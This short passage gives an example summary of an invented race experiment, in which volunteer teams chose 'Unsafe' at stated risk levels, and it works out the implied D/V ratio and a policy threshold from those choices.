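For the invented race, a summary could be this short: "Twenty volunteer teams chose Unsafe 70% of the time at a stated risk of 20%, and 85% of the time at 10%. If they believed those risks, D/V is about 0.42. If they didn't, it could be from 0.08 to 1.43, and sampling error widens that range. The policy makes holding back the better choice at any D/V above 0.25, provided the real competitors believe the risk is 20%."
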